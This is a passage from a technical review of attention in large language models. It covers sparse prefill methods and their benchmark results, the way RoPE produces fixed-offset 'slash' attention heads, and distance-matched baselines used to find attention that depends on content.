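StreamingLLM's score on LLaMA falls to 6.64 at 128K, while full attention scores 74.27. In this test, StreamingLLM kept the first 128 tokens and a window of the 2,048 most recent ones, so the last query could attend to more than half of a 4K prompt but less than 2% of a 128K prompt. This drop shows that a small fixed window is not enough for these tasks. It is weaker evidence that slash lines matter, because SeerAttention selects blocks instead of lines and still scores 72.29.

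FlexPrefill does slightly better than VSPrefill on LLaMA at 128K, without any training. VSPrefill has the higher average on both models.

The baseline scores also depend on the test setup. For full attention on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, *SeerAttention* reports 87.63 at 32K and 84.39 at 64K, while Chen reports 79.82 and 77.48. These differences are several times larger than the gap between VSPrefill and full attention in Chen's table, so scores from the two papers should not be combined.

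The abstract of Chen's preprint claims that VSPrefill preserves 98.35% of full attention's accuracy while running 4.95 times as fast on average at 128K tokens. The accuracy figure matches Qwen's LongBench averages of 41.78 with VSPrefill and 42.48 with full attention. LongBench is weak evidence about 128K prompts, since most of its texts are much shorter. *SeerAttention*, for example, groups LongBench texts into those under 4,000 tokens, those from 4,000 to 8,000, and those over 8,000.

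On RULER at 128K, VSPrefill scored 75.15 with Qwen, about 97.1% of full attention's 77.41. The loss is small, but nearly twice the loss implied by the headline figure. Chen also writes that the loss on RULER stays within 1.1%, "even at 128k tokens". That matches the average over all lengths, which fell by 1.06 points, but the score at 128K fell by 2.26 points.

The LongBench average also hides an uneven result. The table lists some of the 13 tasks for Qwen.

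| Task | Full attention | VSPrefill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 57.61 | 52.59 | −5.02 |
| 2WikiMQA | 40.28 | 37.50 | −2.78 |
| TriviaQA | 85.49 | 84.21 | −1.28 |
| Passage retrieval | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| Qasper | 40.66 | 42.39 | +1.73 |

HotpotQA accounts for more than half of the net loss across the 13 tasks. 2WikiMQA, which has the second-largest drop, also requires facts from several documents. SeerAttention scored 57.39 on HotpotQA, so a sparse method can avoid this loss. Chen had used HotpotQA to argue that recall above 90% is as good as full attention. Either VSPrefill's recall was below 90% in the benchmark run, or the relationship is less reliable than it appears in the plot.

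*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broader test of untrained methods, also found that results depend on the task. It compared six sparse attention methods in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, at lengths from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. During prefill, neither selecting vertical and slash lines nor selecting blocks worked well on all nine tasks. Both small and large models tolerated more skipping on longer prompts. The comparison did not include VSPrefill, so it is unclear whether a trained predictor would do better on the tasks where untrained line selection fails.

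## Slash-dominant heads: how rotary position embedding produces a fixed offset

Chen's diagonal sums show that some heads in Qwen3-4B favour particular distances, but they cannot show why. Cheng and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for the cause in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the heads they studied, the queries, the keys or both are nearly the same for every token before RoPE rotates them. Most of the differences between logits therefore come from the rotation, whose effect depends only on the offset.

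### The average slash score

To find these heads, Cheng and colleagues scored every head at each offset Δ:

slash score = average over prompts of (A[Δ+1, 1] + A[Δ+2, 2] + ... + A[N, N−Δ]) / (N − Δ)

where N is the length of the prompt. This is the average weight along one diagonal, averaged again over prompts. The head in the five-token example has a score of 2.30/4, or about 0.58, at offset 1.

A head counts as slash-dominant at an offset if its average attention score there reaches a threshold, set at 0.1 for offsets 0 to 4. The measurements used 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a set of long-document tasks, with each prompt cut to 6,000 tokens and all entries involving positions 1 to 4 left out. Attention spread evenly across tokens would give an average score of about 0.0014 at offset 1, so the threshold is roughly 70 times that baseline.

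The table counts the heads on their published lists.

| Offset | Gemma-7B (448 heads) | Llama3-8B (1,024 heads) | Qwen2.5-7B (784 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 61 | 23 |
| 1 | 39 | 50 | 86 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 43 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At offset 0, a token attends to itself, so an offset-0 head with a score close to 1 brings in little from other tokens. Twelve of the 16 heads in Gemma's last layer are on the offset-0 list.

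A diagonal can score highly without standing out from its neighbours. Head 0 in Llama's first layer appears on the lists for offsets 1, 2, 3 and 4, with scores of 0.180, 0.159 and 0.109 at offsets 2, 3 and 4. In a plot, this would look more like a blurred band of recent tokens than a line. Some heads in the table are therefore closer to the local windows of MInference's A-shape than to heads that attend mainly at one distance.

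### Previous-token heads

The best-known slash-dominant heads, called previous-token heads, attend to the token just before the current one, at offset 1. The clearest example in the three models is head 7 in Gemma's first layer, with a score of 0.904. The highest scores at offset 1 are 0.699 in Qwen and 0.560 in Llama, so even the top heads in those two models put a good part of their attention weight on other tokens.

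A previous-token head lets a model continue a phrase from earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Anna Berg" and later "Anna" again. The head copies information about the first "Anna" into the vector at "Berg". At the second "Anna", an induction head in a later layer can use that information to attend to "Berg" and predict it as the next word.

Cheng and colleagues describe this circuit as a special case of slash dominance, but that description fits only the circuit's first head. The distance between the second "Anna" and "Berg" depends on the text, as it did in the repeated-list experiment.

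Some heads attend one token back only some of the time. The Gemma head from the section on sinks does so only when the previous token is an apostrophe, so its diagonal would have a few large weights separated by small ones.

### Prompts of random tokens

To rule out repeated phrases and common sentence structures as the cause of high scores, Cheng and colleagues built 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each, drawing every token uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary. These prompts have no grammar or meaning, and repeats occur only by chance.

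| Head (layers and heads numbered from 0) | Offset | Score on LongBench v2 | Score on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 0, head 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, layer 13, head 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.752 |
| Llama, layer 14, head 26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.701 |
| Qwen, layer 21, head 15 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.840 |
| Qwen, layer 0, head 6 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.572 |
| Qwen, layer 0, head 5 | 2 | 0.192 | 0.100 |
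| Qwen, layer 6, head 15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 |

Most slash lines remain when the input is random tokens, and many get stronger. This is good evidence that the model does not need meaningful text to produce them. The weaker lines are less likely to remain. The published table has 38 scores, at most three per offset for each model. Five of them fall below 0.1 on random tokens, four of these at offset 4. Cheng and colleagues lower the threshold to 0.05 when they say that most of the heads remain slash-dominant.

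The increases also show that content affects these heads. Head 3 in Gemma's layer 13 has the same offset in ordinary and random text, but it gives the previous token a third of its attention weight in ordinary text and three quarters in random text. Ordinary text probably contains other tokens that this head attends to because of their meaning.

### Queries and keys with a shared direction

RoPE can produce a continuous line if the vectors it rotates are much the same at every position. To measure how similar they are, Cheng and colleagues stacked a head's queries into a matrix, before rotation, and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Their measure is

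r₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + ... )

which is the share of the queries' total squared length that lies along a single direction. If r₁ is 1, every query is a multiple of the same vector and the matrix has rank one. They did the same for the keys.

In each model, the average r₁ of the slash-dominant heads was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, while other heads had lower values. The lengths of the vectors also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean.

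| Head | Offset | Slash score | r₁ of queries | r₁ of keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 0, head 1 | 2 | 0.302 | 0.918 | 0.991 |
| Llama, layer 14, head 26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.965 | 0.788 |
| Qwen, layer 18, head 7 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.703 |
| Qwen, layer 14, head 25 | 0 | 0.742 | 0.875 | 0.589 |

"Nearly the same for every token" is therefore too strong a description for many heads. In the last row, about 41% of the keys' squared length lies outside the main direction. Even when r₁ is 0.95, the part outside the main direction is typically about 22% as long as the whole vector (the square root of 0.05). Tokens can still raise or lower their own logits in such a head, which fits the changes in strength between ordinary and random text.

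### Why the vectors are so similar

The token vectors that enter these heads are far from rank one, with r₁ between 0.17 and 0.46 for the heads in the published table. The query and key matrices are not close to rank one either, so the similarity must come from how these matrices combine with the token vectors.

Cheng and colleagues traced this in the first layer, where the inputs are the learned embedding vectors for each token. In Gemma, and less clearly in Llama, these embeddings lie close to a cone, meaning that they differ from each other but all make a similar angle with one axis. A head whose query matrix responds mainly to that axis produces nearly the same query for every token.

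Qwen2.5 adds a constant vector, or bias, to every query and another to every key. A large enough bias makes the queries similar to one another, and likewise the keys, even if the embeddings point in many directions. Cheng and colleagues contradict themselves about the size of the biases. They write that the projected embeddings are much longer than the biases and conclude from this that overly large biases cause the near rank-one structure. The biases could not have this effect if the embeddings dominated. In their summary of the same result, they also attribute the structure to overly large biases, and in an appendix they describe the biases as relatively large.

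Their other measurements support the summary, so the text probably has the comparison backwards. Without the bias, the projected embeddings of head 6 in Qwen's first layer spread over dozens of directions, but the complete keys have an r₁ of 0.999. If the projected embeddings had no direction in common, the bias would have to be about 30 times as long as they are to produce this value.

In Qwen, RoPE rotates a nearly constant query and a nearly constant key by their positions, so their dot product depends only on the distance between them. GPT-2 does not use RoPE, so its query bias helps to produce a vertical line rather than a slash.

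### The logit as a sum of cosines

Take one of the two-component pairs that RoPE rotates, with speed θ. Let its part of the query have length a and angle α before rotation, and its part of the key length b and angle β. After rotation, the angles are α + iθ at position i and β + jθ at position j. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair adds

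ab × cos(α + iθ − β − jθ) = A cos(θΔ + φ)

to the logit, where A = ab is the amplitude, φ = α − β is the phase and Δ = i − j. The complete logit, before scaling, is the sum over all pairs:

A₁ cos(θ₁Δ + φ₁) + A₂ cos(θ₂Δ + φ₂) + ... 

This formula holds for any query and key, but in slash-dominant heads A and φ barely change from token to token. The logit is therefore nearly constant along each diagonal, and a slash line appears at an offset where many cosines are near their maximum at the same time.

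For example, a hypothetical head could have three pairs that rotate at 1, 0.3 and 0.01 radians per position, each with amplitude 1 and phase −2θ, where θ is the pair's speed. All three cosines then reach 1 at offset 2.

| Offset | θ = 1 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.01 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.42 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 0.96 | −0.23 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
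| 21 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 2.81 |

The fastest pair accounts for most of the difference in the sum between offset 2 and offset 3. By offset 8 it has rotated almost a full turn, but the middle pair now keeps the sum down. The slowest pair hardly changes over these distances.

Softmax turns these differences into ratios of attention weights. With amplitudes of 1, offset 2 gets only about 1.7 times the weight of offset 3, but with amplitudes of 10 it gets about 155 times the weight. The two faster pairs are nearly aligned again at offset 21, so even with amplitudes of 10, offset 2 gets only about 7 times the weight of offset 21. A head with so few pairs would therefore have a fainter second line at offset 21.

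### The same formula from average queries and keys

Chen reached this formula for Qwen3-4B by treating queries and keys as random vectors from Gaussian distributions with means μ_q and μ_k. If a query and a key are independent, their expected logit is

μ_qᵀ R(Δ) μ_k

where R(Δ) is RoPE's rotation for offset Δ. Splitting the means into pairs gives a sum of cosines again, with amplitudes and phases that come from the two means. Cheng and colleagues assume that each token's vector is close to a common one, while Chen allows the vectors to vary and averages over them.

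The derivation does not need the vectors to be Gaussian, because the expected product of independent vectors depends only on their means, whatever their distribution. Chen fitted Gaussian curves to the components of real queries and keys, but this step does not depend on how well those curves fit.

In his other, more useful experiment, he replaced every query and every key with its average over the prompt before applying RoPE. The peaks in the diagonal sums kept almost the same shape. When he instead averaged over the components of each vector, the peaks moved and spread out. So the average vectors contain the information that sets the offsets, and the peaks can form without differences between tokens.

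Chen acknowledges that a result about expected logits does not carry over directly to attention weights. One reason is that softmax exponentiates the logits, which gives more weight on average to diagonals whose logits vary widely. If the logits along a diagonal are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, their average exponential is about 7.4 times what it would be without variation. Two diagonals with the same average logit can therefore have quite different average weights.

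### Stopping some of the rotation

If a slash line depends on cosines peaking at the same offset, stopping some pairs from rotating should weaken it. Cheng and colleagues divided 64 pairs into 21 fast, 21 medium and 22 slow, then left six pairs unrotated at a time, all from the same group. They describe this as removing frequencies, though an unrotated pair still adds the same amount to the logit at every offset.

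In the three-pair head, the sum at offset 2 exceeds the sum at offset 3 by 0.50. Removing rotation from the fastest pair reduces this gap to 0.04. Removing it from the middle pair instead gives a gap of 0.46, and removing it from the slowest pair leaves the gap at 0.50. The real heads mostly show the same order of effects.

| Head | Offset | Original score | Six fast pairs unrotated | Six medium | Six slow |
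|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 0, head 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Llama, layer 14, head 26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Qwen, layer 21, head 15 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Qwen, layer 19, head 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, layer 19, head 13 | 1 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Gemma, layer 0, head 1 | 4 | 0.101 | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

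The first three rows are strong evidence that fast rotation makes these lines. Cheng and colleagues conclude that both fast and medium pairs matter more than slow ones, but at short offsets the medium pairs often have very little effect.

Several Gemma heads do not fit this pattern. In the fifth row, stopping the rotation of slow pairs lowers the score as much as stopping that of fast pairs, although a slow pair hardly rotates from one position to the next. In the last row, all three changes raise the score by about 70%. Such similar results suggest that something besides the choice of pairs differed between the original and modified runs. Cheng and colleagues do not explain these results.

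Earlier work on Gemma-7B, *Round and Round We Go!* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2025), also found that fast pairs are important. As Cheng and colleagues summarize it, Gemma uses fast pairs to build heads that attend by position and slow pairs to carry meaning. A possible reason is that a slow pair's cosine changes little over a long stretch of text, so a match in content counts about equally wherever the token is. A fast pair can distinguish neighbouring positions, but its contribution to a content match would change sign every few tokens.

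### A proof for a two-layer model

Cheng and colleagues also proved that training can produce a previous-token head under similar conditions. Their model has two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks. Each prompt gives example inputs to a linear function, each followed by its output, and ends with an input whose output the model must predict. During training, the first layer learns to attend one position back, which attaches each input to its output. The second layer then learns to find the example that matches the final input.

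The proof assumes that the embeddings lie on a cone. It also assumes that the cosines of the fast pairs add up to nearly the same value at every offset in the prompt except 0, where the sum is higher. Training then moves this peak to offset 1. In plots for the three real models, the sums have roughly the assumed shape.

Much of the structure is built in, though. The key and value matrices are fixed, and the first layer has access only to the part of each embedding that all tokens share, so it cannot attend by content. The theorem proves that these conditions are sufficient for a slash line to emerge, but not that Llama or Qwen learned their previous-token heads the same way.

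### Lines hundreds or thousands of tokens back

Averaged attention matrices from Qwen also have faint lines at long offsets, such as 804, 937 and 1,934. To study them, Cheng and colleagues searched offsets 500 to 5,000 and lowered the threshold to 0.001. They describe this as five times the baseline for evenly spread attention, which they take to be 1/5,000.

That baseline is about right only at the longest offsets, because evenly spread attention gives higher averages at shorter ones. The next table uses a 6,000-token text.

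| Offset | Threshold | Average under even attention | Threshold relative to even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0014 | about 70 times |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.00045 | 2.2 times |
| 937 | 0.001 | 0.00037 | 2.7 times |
| 1,934 | 0.001 | 0.00028 | 3.6 times |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.00018 | 5.5 times |

At offset 937, a head thus needs less than three times the baseline to count as slash-dominant, so the label means much less at long offsets than at short ones. The search also covers 4,501 offsets in each of Qwen's 784 heads. That makes more than 3.5 million averages, so there are many chances for unusual prompts to push one over the threshold. If the weights along a diagonal average 0.5 in a single prompt, that prompt adds 0.001 to the 500-prompt score, which is enough to reach the threshold by itself.

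However, uniform attention may be too high a baseline for heads with a strong sink. If the first token receives 60% of the weight and the rest is spread evenly, the average at offset 937 is about 0.00015, and the threshold is nearly seven times that.

Random-token prompts again give better evidence than the threshold. The long lines mostly kept their strength on these prompts, so repeated passages or a few unusual documents are unlikely to explain them. In each model, the queries, the keys or both were also close to rank one, with an average r₁ above 0.88. Stopping the rotation of the fast pairs weakened the lines, while stopping that of the medium and slow pairs had little effect.

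The lines are weak. Head 9 in Qwen's first layer passes the threshold at every offset from 912 to 930, but a score of 0.001 at each of these 19 offsets adds up to only about 2% of a token's attention. Lines at long offsets may also be limited to certain layers and models. All the listed Llama heads are in its first two layers, and Cheng and colleagues found none in Gemma. They attribute this to Gemma's context length, although they ran Gemma on the same 6,000-token prompts for the short offsets.

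### Are the distant lines side effects?

A first-layer head in Llama appears on the long-offset list at more than 40 offsets, from 563 to 3,574. A model has no obvious use for this particular set of distances. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that many distant lines, which it calls "ghost" sub-diagonals, are side effects of the way cosines repeat. Its main example is a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B. Averaged over 100 book excerpts of 4,096 tokens, the head's attention has a main line at offset 1 and many fainter lines farther back.

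Offset 21 in the three-pair example is a line of this kind. Du and colleagues proved that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many offsets have logits arbitrarily close to the highest possible value. This is consistent with the near-perfect pulse in Cheng and colleagues' proof, which has to hold only within the length of the prompt. Du and colleagues' theorem doesn't limit how large these offsets are, so it can't be used to predict how many will fall within 6,000 tokens.

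WavePrune removes the repeats by dropping a pair's contribution once the offset exceeds the pair's period, the number of positions it takes to complete a full rotation. In the example, the periods are about 6, 20.9 and 628 positions. The sum at offset 2 stays at 3.00, while the sum at offset 21 falls from 2.81 to 0.98 because only the slowest pair still counts. In the Qwen3-8B head, the extra lines disappeared and the one at offset 1 remained.

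Du and colleagues then applied this to whole models without retraining them. The table gives average scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Ordinary RoPE | First period only |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral3-3B | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 38.2 | 35.2 |

Four of the five models did at least as well without the repeated cosines, so they apparently did not need distant lines that depend on them. Llama3.1-8B dropped three points. The method also changes logits in heads with no slash lines, so neither the gains nor the drop can be attributed to the lines alone. Du and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models with this change from the start. These did better than models without it on texts twice as long as those in training, and had about the same loss as those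 models at the training length.

It now seems better to assume by default that the lines at offsets of 500 or more are a side effect of RoPE than that they serve a useful function. The same cosine formula explains both these lines and the ones at short offsets, but that doesn't mean the model uses both.

### Do slash lines depend on the prompt?

In a blog post about their study, Cheng and colleagues write that slash-dominant heads are intrinsic to the model and "do not depend on the input prompt". But Chen calls the sparse pattern "strictly input-dependent", and Jiang and colleagues also found that the lines move when the text changes. The groups disagree mostly because they measured different things.

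Averaging over 500 prompts favours slash lines that keep the same offset across prompts over those caused by a repeated passage in one document. Cheng and colleagues also skipped offsets 5 to 499, because position and meaning are hard to separate there. Their result therefore covers only stable lines at offsets below 5 or above 499, and provides little evidence about how many other slash lines a prompt may have.

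Chen's phrase refers to the whole pattern, including the vertical lines, and is based on plots of one head for two prompts. Heavy hitters change position when the words change. His derivation implies that the offsets are stable as long as the average query and key stay about the same across prompts.

MInference's test with fixed positions has a similar limitation, because Jiang and colleagues fixed the columns and blocks as well as the diagonals. Some of the diagonals may also have been selected only because they crossed a vertical line, and those crossings move whenever the heavy hitter does. The collapse in key-value retrieval is strong evidence that a sparse mask has to adapt to the prompt, but it does not show that the offset of a previous-token head changes.

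There are thus at least two kinds of slash line. RoPE and nearly constant vectors produce lines whose offsets stay the same across prompts, though their strength varies, while matching content produces lines whose offsets depend on the text. A method that computes only selected diagonals could store the fixed offsets in advance but would have to find the others for each prompt.

The stable lines can fairly be called intrinsic to the model, but the random-token test cannot establish Cheng and colleagues' stronger claim that they are intrinsic to the architecture. All heads in a layer share the same architecture and RoPE rotation speeds, yet only some become slash-dominant, and at different offsets. The lines depend on training as well as RoPE, because the learned matrices and biases set the amplitudes and phases.

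### Other position encodings and the effect on output

All three models in the study use RoPE, and Cheng and colleagues leave other position encodings to future work. They expect that ALiBi, which lowers each logit in proportion to distance, might also allow stable slash lines. Slash lines might depend more on context in models that have no explicit position signal or add one only at the input.

Slash lines also occur without RoPE. Jiang and colleagues found them in the encoder of Flan-UL2, which, like other T5-type models, adds a learned number to each logit according to distance. The cosine formula is therefore one explanation of fixed offsets that applies only to models with RoPE.

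Cheng and colleagues also didn't remove slash-dominant heads to see how the output changed. Their closest experiment compressed query and key matrices that needed only a few directions, in whichever heads had them. Qwen kept its LongBench average, 37.84 compared with 37.80, after losing 6.5% of its query and key parameters. Llama lost 5.9%, and its average fell slightly, from 38.60 to 38.00.

Although these averages stayed stable, scores on code fell sharply, from 49.27 to 35.99 for Llama and from 63.65 to 57.13 for Qwen. Compression also tests only whether a simpler matrix can do a head's work. Compressing a head that contributed nothing would be harmless too, so the stable averages don't show how much the models rely on their slash lines.

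## Subtracting the average for each distance to find content-dependent attention

The average weights that reveal stable slash lines can also serve as a baseline. If a head usually gives almost no weight to tokens 500 positions back, a large weight at that distance probably depends on which tokens are involved. Subtracting the average for each offset leaves

B[i,j] = A[i,j] − Ā(i − j)

where Ā(Δ) is the head's mean weight over all pairs of tokens at offset Δ in a large set of texts, a form of diagonal aggregation. Take a hypothetical head with a mean weight of 0.04 at offset 1 and 0.0005 at offset 500.

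| Offset | Weight | Mean at this offset | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.0395 | 80 |

A weight of 0.04 is ordinary for the previous token but 80 times the usual weight for a token 500 positions back.

The method assumes that a head has a stable distance profile. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) supports this for four models on short texts. The importance of each position stayed stable across texts and when the words were scrambled, though the paper measured each position's effect on the prediction rather than attention weights.

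Some of what remains after subtraction is not due to content. In the five-token example, the weights at offset 2 are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.03, with a mean of 0.16. Subtraction leaves 0.24 for the first token and −0.11 and −0.13 for the other two. The vertical line at the first token remains, and that token's large weight raises the mean enough to push the other entries below zero. Sinks therefore have to be excluded before averaging.

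Row length also affects B. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a 300-token text, its mean weight at offset 1 is about 0.018. The weight there is 0.1 in row 10 and 0.003 in row 300, so B is positive near the start and negative near the end even though the head ignores content.

The baseline can also include content-dependent attention. In the repeated-list experiment by Bajaj and colleagues, the line at offset 999 came from matching content. An average over those prompts would contain nearly all of that attention, so subtracting it would make the induction heads look inactive.

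### Models trained on an artificial grammar

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used this subtraction in *Physics of Language Models* on models with GPT-2's architecture and 86 million parameters. They trained the models on strings from context-free grammars, which build a string by repeatedly replacing a symbol with a sequence of other symbols. In their main grammars, each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. After six rounds, only the digits 1, 2 and 3 remain. Most strings are 200 to 400 digits long.

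The models received only the digits, and the same short run of digits can come from several different symbols, so nearby digits alone are often not enough to parse the string. The textbook solution is dynamic programming, which works out which symbols could have produced each short stretch, then combines the results to do the same for longer stretches.

Attention depended mainly on distance, even in a model that used GPT-2's learned position vectors instead of RoPE. Some heads concentrated on short distances and others on long ones. To find out how well a model could predict using position alone, Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model whose attention weights depended only on the offset, and another whose heads spread attention evenly over the last 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 tokens. The table shows how far each model's predictions for the hardest main grammar were from the true probabilities,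 measured by KL divergence (lower is better).

| Attention | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Content and learned position vectors (GPT-2) | 0.00455 |
| Content and relative positions | 0.00043 |
| Content and RoPE | 0.00060 |
| Offset only | 0.00093 |
| Fixed, even windows | 0.00112 |

Both models without content-dependent attention did better than the standard GPT-2 design but worse than the models that combined content with relative positions or RoPE. Attention based on position probably works better on these grammars than on ordinary language. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the two restricted models do much worse on text from Wikipedia and books.

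Subtracting the average attention for each distance showed that heads attended more to tokens at the ends of constituents. A constituent is a stretch of the string generated from a single grammar symbol, like a phrase in a sentence. Attention was highest on the constituent's final token and fell quickly one or two tokens to either side. It was stronger when the attending token also ended a constituent, and strongest toward the nearest such ending. Different layers specialized in different levels of the grammar.

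Dynamic programming would require attention to this position, because a model at the end of the second of two neighbouring constituents needs information about the first to combine them. Allen-Zhu and Li used a simple linear classifier to recover a constituent's symbol from the model's vectors at or next to the constituent's last token.

### What a known grammar makes it possible to check

Because a program generated the strings, Allen-Zhu and Li knew where every constituent ended at every level without having to judge a plot by eye or rely on a linguist's analysis. They could also move the supposed boundary by one token and test whether attention fell, using as many new strings as they wanted.

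Moving the attended token away from a boundary reduced attention sharply, but moving the attending token reduced it less. This difference fits the grammar's ambiguity because, as Allen-Zhu and Li explain, a model may need to read a few more digits before it can tell that a constituent has ended.

Comparing attention with the known grammar can show that the two line up, but not that the model needs this attention. In the hardest grammar, a linear classifier identified the symbols just below the root with 93.9% accuracy from the vectors of the offset-only model, compared with 93.5% for the model with content and relative positions. The offset-only model cannot attend specifically to boundaries, yet its vectors contain about as much information about the grammar. Boundary attention is therefore weaker evidence for a dynamic-programming algorithm than it first appears.

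A model can also learn a known grammar without its attention resembling the grammar's structure. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets. An easily interpretable model would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. The trained models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention typically did not follow this pattern. Wen and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, even uniform attention in the second layer is enough for perfect predictions.

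### A census of Mistral-7B

Ordinary text has no answer key like this, so researchers must choose their own categories. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. It assigned each attention weight to an "operation" according to the attended token's distance, its type or its relation to the attending token. The categories therefore describe where attention goes, which is only indirect evidence of what a head does with the information.

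He first excluded the sinks, which he defined broadly as the beginning-of-sequence token, the first 64 positions, line breaks and any token that received more than 5% of a window's attention. The sinks received about 60% of all attention. The table shows how the rest was distributed, with some of his smaller categories combined.

| Attended token | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The attending token itself | 7.2% |
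| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| The token after an earlier occurrence of the current token or of a similar internal state | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Sentence and paragraph starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |

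Few heads specialized in one category. In the median head, the largest category held only 23% of the non-sink attention.

### Longer matches attract more attention

Oskin used a distance-matched baseline to study repeated phrases. Suppose a novel contains "the old stone bridge" and, some pages later, "the old stone". When the model reaches the second "stone", the three most recent tokens match the three before the earlier "bridge".

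For each match length, Oskin divided the weight on the token after the match by the head's mean weight in the same distance range. He calls this ratio the lift, and a lift of 1 means no preference. He excluded the sinks and used 192 million query-key pairs for the calculation.

| Head (layers and heads numbered from 0) | One-token match | Two tokens | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, weighted by attention | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
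| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Layer 20, head 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| Layer 20, head 23 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Most of the increase in lift comes when the match grows from one token to two. Of the 107 heads with a lift of at least 3 for a one-token match, 101 had a lift at least 1.5 times as high for longer matches.

These numbers would be hard to interpret without the baseline, because writers often repeat a word soon after using it, and a head that favours recent tokens could therefore appear to favour matches. The results changed little when Oskin included only tokens at least 65 positions back.

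However, the baseline does not account for word type. The token after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, and a head that favours such words would have a lift above 1 without detecting any match. This preference could explain part of the pooled lift of 1.71, but it is a poor explanation for a lift of 176.

Exact matching doesn't fully explain which earlier passage a head selects. Oskin took 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and predicted that the next token would be whatever followed the occurrence the heads attended to. Adding this rule to a simple word-based forecaster raised its agreement with Mistral's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. The best rule that chose an occurrence from the text alone raised it by 0.96 points.

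One text-only rule picked the occurrence with the longest match, and it agreed with the heads about half the time. In about four out of five cases where the rule was wrong and the heads were right, the occurrence the heads chose had no matching tokens before it. For example, the model completed "to pay the" with "coach", after "to tell the coach" earlier in the same scene. Oskin cautions that these cases have little overlap by construction, and that he did not measure how common such occurrences are among all the candidates.

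### Function words far back in the text

Function words, such as articles, that were at least 65 tokens back received about a sixth of the non-sink attention, or about 7% of all attention. Oskin reports that this attention matches none of the operations he studied. This is partly because he defined distant content words as a separate category and left distant function words as the remainder.

The 17.3% share also has no distance baseline. For a token at position 1,500, about 95% of the available positions are at least 65 tokens back, so uniform attention would put far more weight on distant words of both kinds than the roughly 36% they received. The 17.3% is sizeable, but it does not show that heads prefer distant function words.

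Oskin's forecasting test is more informative. A copying rule based on the 16 heads with the most attention on function words improved agreement by only 0.14 and 0.06 points on the two halves of the data, less than any rule that ignored attention. He concludes that distant function words act like sinks. This fits Dangal and Shakya's finding that extra attention to function words brought no clear gain.

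But a head could use these words for something other than copying, such as tracking style or sentence structure, and the forecasting test would not detect it. Oskin did not disable any heads in the census. He notes that the sink share and the share for distant content words depend on the 2,048-token window, so the proportions may be quite different in a text of 100,000 tokens.

### When differences and ratios disagree

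Allen-Zhu and Li subtract the baseline, while Oskin divides by it. Subtraction separates position from content only if the two add up in the attention weight. Softmax makes this unlikely. Even if a logit is the sum of a position term p and a content term c, the weight is

A[i,j] = exp(p) × exp(c) / Zᵢ

where Zᵢ is the total for the row. Position and content now multiply. Suppose a content match triples the weight at any distance. With the means from the first example, and ignoring the small change in Zᵢ, the weight rises from 0.04 to 0.12 at offset 1 and from 0.0005 to 0.0015 at offset 500. The ratio is 3 in both cases, but the differences are 0.08 and 0.001.

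This affects Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about the nearest boundary. They argue that without subtraction the comparison might be meaningless, because a head that prefers short distances would favour anything nearby. But if position and content multiply, subtraction does not remove this preference. A head that tripled its attention to every boundary would still have a larger B at the nearest one. Their finding that attention falls when the boundary moves by one token is safer, since neighbouring positions have similar baselines.

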